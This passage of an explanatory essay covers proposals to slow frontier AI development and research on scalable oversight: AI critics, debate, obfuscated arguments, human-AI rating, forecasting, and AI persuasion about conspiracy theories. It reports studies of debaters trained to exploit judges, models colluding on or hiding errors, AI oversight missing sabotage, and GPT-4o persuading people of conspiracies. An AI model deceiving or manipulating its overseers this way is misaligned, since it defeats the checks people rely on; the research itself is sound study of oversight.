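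In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei also welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

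### Measuring a slowdown

Nobody can verify that AI development has slowed without a way to measure its pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should agree on limits that nobody crosses until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone guessing between four equally likely options. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

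The subject is urgent because OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). In terms of perplexity, that is a fall of about 14% a year instead of 2%.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable.

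Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be worse, so it might pass as a weaker model. They think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other proposals for slowing AI development. Comparing companies is also harder because OpenAI measured its models on its own code.

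In the race model, teams can make everyone less safe by telling rivals how capable they are. Sharing loss curves may be risky for this reason, since the curves could show two companies that they are almost level. But the teams in the model never learn how careful their rivals are being, and an agreement to slow down requires that information. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company has stopped training without revealing how good its models are.

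METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early attempt at close outside inspection. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Rivals therefore have to trust METR's judgement. AP (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

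### What is holding them back?

One explanation is that the incentives to race are too strong. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait its chief executive recommended, and The Straits Times attributes the gap to investors and competition. Martin notes that AI shares fell after the September announcements, so companies can lose market value just for talking about restraint.

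Anthropic delayed pretraining without any promise from its rivals, which it would not have done if racing were always the better choice. The payoff tables can't explain this because they allow only two choices. The race model explains it better, because in that model a leader that knows it is ahead can use some of its lead, but not all of it, for safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A leader could abandon this kind of restraint as soon as a rival catches up.

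Sceptics think the calls for restraint serve the companies making them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic's appeal in June was a genuine call to slow down. It is hard to prove that a belief is self-serving, but fairly easy to see which companies each proposal would help. A compulsory wait after every new model would delay all developers equally, so the leader would stay ahead. A common limit on capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up.

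Anthropic has chosen to wait, and OpenAI has proposed a limit. If Anthropic is ahead, each company favours the restraint that would suit it best. This is only weak evidence of a selfish motive, because Anthropic's wait currently binds nobody else, so Anthropic loses some of its lead. Companies further behind also endorsed a slower pace in September, which they would have little reason to do if the plan only protected the leader. However, the endorsement required almost nothing of them.

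Anthropic's "race to the top" may also add to the pressure Anthropic complains about. Amodei says that new recruits tell the employers they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and those employers then take more interest in it. This does change the payoffs, since careful companies gain staff. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the strategy pushes rivals both to copy Anthropic's safety practices and to race, which is a bad tradeoff if those practices are inadequate.

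The remaining explanation is that companies want to slow down but don't trust each other to do it. Nearly all their statements since June fit this, and OpenAI and Anthropic have now published figures they would once have kept secret. However, a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also say that it was only waiting for others, because it loses nothing by saying so. A leading company seems willing to accept small delays alone, but longer ones probably need either trust or a law that changes the incentives.

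Putting evaluators with real access inside all four companies would be a fair test of whether lack of assurance keeps them from accepting longer waits. If it does, they should then accept waits closer to 60 days than to 14. If they still don't, more inspection won't help unless somebody can also penalise the company that races. AI systems might eventually do some of the evaluators' checking without passing on secrets.

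## AI assistance for people who check AI output

Evaluators working inside an AI company would have far more code and test results to check than they could read, just as the hospital's reviewer can't read all four thousand lines of the dose checker. AI can do much of that reading, but people still have to decide whether to believe what it reports, and they bring the same biases to that decision. In experiments, people with AI help are usually more accurate than people working alone, but often less accurate than the AI alone.

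### A critic, a debate and a search for evidence

An AI critic looks for flaws in another AI's work. For example, it might flag a line in an AI-written dose checker that treats pounds as kilograms. A human reviewer then decides whether the critic is right.

When an AI critic flags a possible fault, the reviewer doesn't have to find it, but still has to check the warning and be able to recognise a real fault. Suppose 10 of 100 files contain a fault, and the critic flags nine of those and 18 sound files. Two-thirds of its warnings are false alarms, so a reviewer who accepts them all will send back twice as many sound files as faulty ones. A reviewer who gets tired of false alarms may start to dismiss correct warnings too. The tenth faulty file has no warning, so the reviewer may approve it because of automation bias.

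Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. It works like this:

1. One AI argues that the dose checker is safe to use, and a second copy of the same AI argues that it isn't.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, each tries to show where the other's argument goes wrong.
3. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. If the developer is using debate to train the AI, the winner gets the reward.

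Debate depends on true arguments persuading the judge more easily than false ones, so it has to be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. If the judge instead goes by confidence, fluency or agreement with what they already believed, training will reward those qualities.

An assistant can also search for sources on a claim, pick out the relevant passages and leave the verdict to a human rater. The rater must be able to tell whether the passages support the claim, and has to trust that the assistant hasn't left out any that contradict it.

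Irving and Amanda Askell argued in a 2019 essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, that researchers should run experiments to find out whether people meet these conditions, because debate could fail from human bias even if the AI worked perfectly. In these experiments, people would play the part of the AI where necessary.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read it, and 74% of the time after "consultancy", in which they talked to only one such person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When AI models replaced the human experts, judges did about equally well with debate (78%) and consultancy (80%), partly because the models of the time were poor at quoting useful passages.

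*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles ordinary use of AI, because a person usually has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. However, ordinary models are right much more than half the time, and this matters a great deal.

### Judges who already trust the AI

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had been told that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Someone who believes this starts out favouring the AI's answer. Confirmation bias could then make their own checks less likely to catch an error in it.

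In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They answered each question alone, questioned the AI for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The AI's answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's answer.

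Recchia and colleagues found that participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had originally answered wrong. In 40 of these conversations, the participant got the AI to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies. In another 20, the AI gave the right answer this time. But an overall score of 71% implies that participants also got about 100 questions wrong that the AI had originally answered correctly, so their doubts introduced more errors than they corrected.

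Half the participants also read two arguments by the AI, one for each answer, before questioning it. This is close to a one-round debate. These participants scored 73%, against 69% for those who saw no arguments, but the arguments made no significant difference to how much people improved. They did help on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall, though, people who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities (an average error score of 0.376, against 0.329 for the others; lower is better), probably because the others trusted the AI more and it was usually right. A less reliable AI might have reversed that result.

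Study 2 gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. They saw the AI's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half of the freelancers also got a list of things to look up, written by the same AI.

The list didn't help. Participants who had it averaged 73%, compared with 74% for those who didn't, both again slightly below the 75% they could have scored without doing any work. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful to a non-expert. A separate group of ten people, who could search the web but didn't see the AI's answer, also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, but the group was too small to show that they did so because they hadn't seen the AI's answer.

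More worryingly, doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer on average, even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. The research still had some value, since their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong.

One of the questions suggests how this could happen. Participants chose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed by one word. The AI's answer went through the whole sentence, including the opening words, which were the same in both translations. Someone who looked up "at the funeral" and confirmed the AI's translation would have learned almost nothing about which option was right. Suppose such a detail checks out 95% of the time when the AI's final answer is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. A judge who was 75% sure should then become 76% sure.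 A judge who treats the detail as three times as likely to check out when the answer is right will become 90% sure.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants made roughly this mistake, gaining confidence in the final answer whenever they found support for any part of the argument. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the search results on these difficult topics would have misled an unbiased reader too. It would help to have a large group who researched the questions before seeing the AI's answer.

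The AI models in both studies were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023. We can infer little about today's models from their accuracy, but the way people judge AI output has presumably changed much less. Recchia and colleagues also warn against concluding much about scalable oversight in general from the failure of two simple methods.

### What people knew that the model didn't

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable AI model while answering exam questions and questions about long texts. These people did better than both the model alone and people without it. Bowman and colleagues thought careful questioning of the model had helped.

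Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that longer questioning was associated with worse answers on the exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Conversation length made no difference on the reading questions.

They suggest that many participants simply answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. This strategy scores 20% plus 70% of the remaining 80%, or 76%, which is 6 points better than the model alone. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the strategy scores 98.4%, a gain of only 0.4 points, because the person can answer very few of the questions the model gets wrong. The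 strategy also involves no checking of the model's answers, so it can't catch errors on questions the person can't answer.

The length of the conversations is weak evidence for this, since people would ask more about harder questions anyway. But the possibility still undermines the conclusion that people were catching the model's errors by questioning it.

### Leaving out the AI's verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two changes that made human raters useful alongside a more accurate AI. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was factually accurate. An AI that searched the web judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several human raters.

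The first change was to ask people only about the sentences on which the AI was unsure. Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using human ratings for those sentences and AI ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

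The researchers then varied which parts of the AI's work on those 280 sentences raters could see. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help, and 73.3% of the time when they saw the search results and the passages the AI had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. This was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, without lowering it on those the AI had got wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right (up to 86%), but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Raters who saw the AI argue for both verdicts did about as well as those without help, possibly because they ignored the arguments.

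The combined system reached 91.3% when several raters judged each sentence and could see the evidence. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the researchers compared it with an earlier round and many raters could take part in both. In a later round, unaided raters had become much better at the task, and combining their ratings with the AI's reached 90.3%. By then, showing raters the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced it, so help that suits beginners can evidently hinder more experienced raters.

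### Debates that changed people's minds

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges with strong prior beliefs about the subject. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it, and they assessed whether claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the judge could ask questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, by about the same amount in both groups. When judges instead heard from a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

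The paper's most prominent figure, 15.2 points, is the gap between debate and the single adviser among judges with mainstream views. About half of that gap arose because the adviser made those judges perform worse.

The sessions with a single adviser also suggest that people are easier to persuade of right answers than wrong ones, though this is a rough test. Judges who were wrong at first switched 75% of the time when the AI adviser argued for the right answer, while judges who were right at first switched 51% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

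*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser was about 50%. The gain from debate is large, but the starting accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so debate would produce some of the gain even if it only made mistaken judges unsure. Another group, who read a debate and then answered a related question, scored 58.4%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing.

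Combining several judges' votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues added up the votes after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the question added nothing to the gain from the debate.

Replacing the human judges with AI wouldn't reliably remove the bias. Carro and colleagues told one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold a false belief about the topic, and its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. The debate seems to have given it more reasons to keep that belief. Of the four other commercial models given false beliefs, three became more accurate, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 17% to 6%. Debate didn't significantly improve the accuracy of any of the three small open models in the study.

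Critics have had mixed results too. In a 2024 experiment described by Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT was better than individual people at finding mistakes in code, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated what makes a critic useful, with weaker AI models as judges of code and logic puzzles. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairs it was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had given its objections, summarising them instead.

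Elasky and colleagues can't say which of these conditions mattered more because they had only five pairs. The second seems similar to how people behave, though. When a reviewer stops reading the code because a critic has read it, the reviewer's independent check is lost, and the critic's check is a useful replacement only if the critic is good.

### Why the results differ

The table compares experiments in which people judged after hearing one AI or human expert, or after hearing arguments for both answers.

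| Experiment | What the experts could draw on | Score from always trusting one expert | Judges who heard one expert | Judges who heard both sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human experts | A story the judges couldn't read | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Scientific sources | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Technical knowledge | 50% | 49% | 58% |
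| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | Specialist knowledge | 75% | 69% | 73% |

In every row, judges did better after hearing both sides, though the difference in the last row is small and could be due to chance. The experiments differ mostly in the baseline that debate is compared with. If an AI adviser is wrong half the time, judges gain nothing by trusting it, so anything that stops them from believing it will seem to help. If it is right 75% of the time, judges should believe it on questions they can't answer themselves, and if it is right 95% of the time, hardly any human judge will match its accuracy.

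Both comparisons are fair. The unreliable adviser represents an AI that might be arguing for a falsehood, which is what debate is meant to guard against. The reliable one represents the AI that most people use. One could reasonably conclude that debate protects people against a dishonest AI and adds little to an honest and capable one, though an overseer often doesn't know which kind they have.

Debate also seems to help more when it gives judges information they lack. Judges who can't read a story benefit from a debater who quotes the passage that settles the question. Carro and colleagues think this explains why AI judges gained much more in some earlier studies than in theirs, where the models probably knew most of the facts already. In Bowman's experiment, by contrast, the human may have supplied useful knowledge that the model lacked.

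Judges can also rely too much on the AI's answer if they see it before they start checking. In the Google DeepMind experiments, raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its reasoning and verdict along with the evidence, but not when they saw only the evidence. Recchia's participants saw the verdict before they did any research. Designers can hide a verdict on whether a sentence is accurate, but the judge can often guess it. The hospital's reviewer knows the agent's verdict is that the dose checker is finished, because the agent delivered the code and all its tests pass. Recchia and colleagues warn that such guesses could bias a judge before any debate begins.

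### Flaws that nobody can find

All these debates were short. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words so that people would keep paying attention. A real dispute about whether four thousand lines of code are safe could run to hundreds of pages, and a judge might lose track of it long before the end. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the original proposal for debate already included the caveat that people might not understand the debates.

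The usual answer is that the judge doesn't have to read everything, because the debaters can narrow the dispute. Suppose the AI that opposes the launch can identify the faulty line. It points to the half of the program that contains the line, then to the correct half of that half, and so on. After 12 rounds, the dispute has narrowed from four thousand lines to one, and the judge only has to decide whether that line confuses pounds with kilograms.

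This fails if the honest AI can tell that something is wrong but not where. For example, it may have noticed that the program sometimes gives absurd doses but not know why. It then has to guess which half to pick in each round, and has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of guessing right every time. The judge sees one AI with a complete explanation and another that can't name an error, and will probably side with the wrong one. Researchers call an explanation an obfuscated argument when it has so many plausible steps that even a capable opponent can't find the false one.

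Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around this in 2025. One AI breaks its argument into steps, and the other gives the probability that each step is true instead of having to identify the false one. If it gives each of 100 independent steps a 97% probability, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%, so the judge can reject the argument without knowing where it fails. The proposal has a mathematical proof, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the result as conditional, and someone would have to show that a real argument meets the conditions.

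Proofs of this kind also tend to treat the human as reliable on the few questions that remain. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for mistakes by including two error rates for each round, one for how often a check would pass a false claim and one for how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these add up to a 15% chance of missing a false claim, and the rounds are independent, the claim will survive three rounds only about 0.3% of the time. Confirmation bias could undermine that independence, because a judge who is already convinced may make the same mistake in every round, which would keep the chance of a miss near 15%.

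*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes replacing debate with a kind of mediation, in which two AIs try to settle their disagreement. The theory is that the truth is the easiest thing for them to agree on. The outcome then doesn't depend on a person catching the mistake, which a confused judge could fail to do. But two copies of the same model may share an error, or a reason to hide one, and could then quickly agree on a falsehood.

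A less demanding response is to keep the exchange short. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave their AI judges nearly all the benefit of a full debate, and that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. They tested this on code and puzzles, where the judge could check a specific objection against the problem itself. The result may not hold for questions of judgement, where a good reply could change how the judge sees the first objection.

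A larger gap in the evidence is that the debaters in the recent human trials were ordinary models following instructions, not models trained to win. A model that had practised on thousands of human judges might learn which false arguments persuade them. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which debate training improved a model's mathematics but also taught it to exploit the AI judge. They cite another in which debate training made a model less likely to earn rewards by cheating than the standard method did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so we don't yet know how human judges would cope with a debater trained to win.

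### When a person improves on an AI checker

Suppose a company already has an AI that checks other AIs' work, and wants to know whether adding a person would help. If the person decides some cases in place of the AI, the change in overall accuracy is

share of cases sent to the person × (person's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Jain and colleagues used an AI's confidence to choose which sentences to send to people, and sent 280 of 1,918 (14.6%). The AI was more accurate on average, but people were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on the sentences they were sent, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. When the raters were more practised and could see evidence, their advantage on those sentences was 24 points, and overall accuracy rose by 3.5 points.

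Choosing between an AI's answer and a human one, question by question, often doesn't improve accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a mixture of exam questions, fact-checking, long documents and signs of deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect system for choosing between them would have reached about 78%. The actual system reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone that could easily be chance. The AI's confidence was too similar on its right and wrong answers to show when a person was needed.

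Deception was the most frustrating case. People were better at spotting manipulation and the signs of everyday fraud, and the AI was better at spotting technical sabotage, so combining them should have helped. But on those questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Breaking the task into smaller questions for people didn't help either. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI wrote questions about gardening and none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously.

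Xu and colleagues used members of the public as raters, and experts might have contributed more. Their results on AI help also resembled earlier findings. When raters saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, their accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. Most of the gain came from adopting correct suggestions, and accuracy did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong.

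A company could instead let the person see every answer and overrule the AI. The person then helps only if the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they spoil:

share of AI answers that are wrong × how often the person corrects them > share that are right × how often the person spoils them

In Recchia's first study, the AI was wrong on 25% of the questions. People corrected 37.5% of those answers, which raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points, but they also changed about 18% of the right answers to wrong ones, which lowered it by about 13. The net effect gets worse as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change. If the AI were right 95% of the time, people correcting and introducing errors at the same rates would reduce accuracy to about 80%. To break even, they would have to change fewer than 2% of the right answers to wrong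 ones.

The company could treat each objection as a reason to recheck the answer instead of letting it overrule the AI. Out of 1,000 answers from the 95% accurate AI, these people would question about 19 of the 50 wrong ones and 171 of the right ones. That means nine unnecessary rechecks for each error found, which would be worthwhile for software that checks drug doses but not for trivia questions.

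## AI assistance for forecasting and correcting beliefs

The judges in those debates mostly had to choose between two answers. People who decide whether to release an AI system more often have to estimate probabilities, such as the chance of a serious fault in the hospital's dose checker. AI could help with that too, but it is easy to confuse whether the AI is accurate, whether it persuades people, and whether it makes their estimates more accurate.

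Suppose a thorough review of the evidence would put the chance of a serious fault at 35%, and a board member puts it at 10%. An AI that estimates 40% is fairly accurate, but its estimate doesn't help if the board member ignores it. If the board member moves halfway towards it, to 25%, they become more accurate. If the AI instead estimates 2% and the board member again moves halfway, to 6%, they become less accurate. An experiment that measures only what share of the distance people move towards the AI's estimate can't distinguish these last two outcomes.

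### AI against human forecasters

Forecasting is a useful first case because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The forecasting site Metaculus runs this seasonal contest for both people and AI systems. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but changed position within a year in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville now works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

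Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time (*p* = 0.935), so this was effectively a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
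| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

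ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar result. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports a score of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for ordinary language models. Harford's explanation of the scale fits the formula 100 × (1 − √*B*). *B* is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50, so even the best forecasters, human or AI, are far from perfect. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to everything that happened, and 31.1% to everything that didn't, would score 68.9.

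The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. On questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters also see the market's price, so an AI could do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown, and that none beat it after adjusting for the number of entries tested. The superforecasters didn't demonstrably beat the price either, so there is reason to doubt how much insight both groups have, but this doesn't suggest that people are ahead.

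### The forecasts an overseer needs

Overseers usually want to know what would happen if they acted differently. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" conditional forecasts. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI was significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

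Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a board that is deciding whether to delay a launch. Suppose that 20 of 100 planned launches each have a 20% chance of an accident, and the other 80 each have a 4% chance. Delaying a launch by three months halves its risk. Companies delay 16 of the risky launches but only 8 of the safer ones. About 7.3% of the delayed launches will then have an accident, compared with 4.8% of the launches that aren't delayed. A board that asked "if we delay, how likely is an accident?" would get the higher figure, even though delay halves the risk of every launch.

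Estimating the effect of the delay itself requires a causal forecast, which is hard to confirm from real events because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. The Institute's researchers are therefore testing AI on a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch the result. AI progress is also hard to forecast, since people and AI have both repeatedly underestimated it.

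### People who forecast with an AI

An AI that forecasts well won't necessarily make its users forecast well. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 991 people one of three assistants to use while forecasting six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights on a given day. Two assistants used GPT-4 Turbo. They told one to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things had happened before). The third was a weaker model instructed not to forecast.

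| Assistant | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, careful | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, deliberately biased | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both GPT-4 Turbo groups did much better than the group with the weaker model. The biased assistant seems as useful as the careful one only because of one question about the Bitcoin network's computing power.

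The biased assistant's success is surprising because its own forecasts were very inaccurate. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of flights by 46%, yet its users had the smallest errors of any group on that question, so they can't simply have copied it. It may have given them a sensible range or reminded them of relevant facts, but, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, the trial doesn't isolate the reason. The trial also had no group without AI, so the gain is relative to a weak assistant that gave no forecasts.

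How people use the AI may matter more than which AI they have. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in which 77 people forecast questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 25.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Error |
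| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four AI models alone, on average | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

The people who used AI to check a guess forecast worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Confirmation bias could explain this, if they asked questions that invited agreement and became more confident in what they already thought. But this group had only nine people, and Ming sorted participants into groups afterwards, based on how they had worked. The nine who reasoned with the AI were also more curious and intellectually humble than the rest, and might have forecast well anyway. The result for the group that mostly adopted the AI's answer is also odd, since even the weakest model alone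 had an error of only 7.1.

#### When everyone asks the same model

AI advice that improves each person's forecast may help a group less, because people who consult the same AI no longer give independent opinions. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) makes this point about prediction markets, where identical advice may leave the population's total information unchanged. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for evidence that this loss of independence made groups less accurate and found none that was consistent.

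Consulting several models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. When *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging them helps as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For these three models, that is about 1.2 independent forecasters. But the correlation doesn't prove that the models share a bias. Two forecasters who both gave a 50% chance of heads on every coin toss would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same tosses would surprise them both.

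Averaging human forecasts with an AI's is more promising when the people are about as good as the AI and make different mistakes. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) found that models' forecasts improved by 17–28% when they were given the median human forecast, but that averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a more recent tournament on business ventures in which the best model outperformed the best person, and combining the two did not help.

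### Talking people out of false beliefs

Most false beliefs never become forecasting questions, so researchers have also tested whether a conversation with an AI can correct them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

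This result surprised many psychologists, who had thought such beliefs served emotional needs and so wouldn't change in response to evidence. Later work suggests that most of the effect came from the evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues found a similar effect when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the AI lost most of its effect when it had to persuade people without facts.

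In the 2024 experiments, the AI was accurate and its users became more accurate, but only because the researchers had told it to argue for the truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 people each talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. People trusted the AI more after it had argued for the theory.

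In a more hopeful result from the same paper, GPT-4o became far less effective at spreading conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. Truth therefore seems to have some advantage in these conversations, but only if something makes the AI stick to accurate information.

### Persuasive and less accurate

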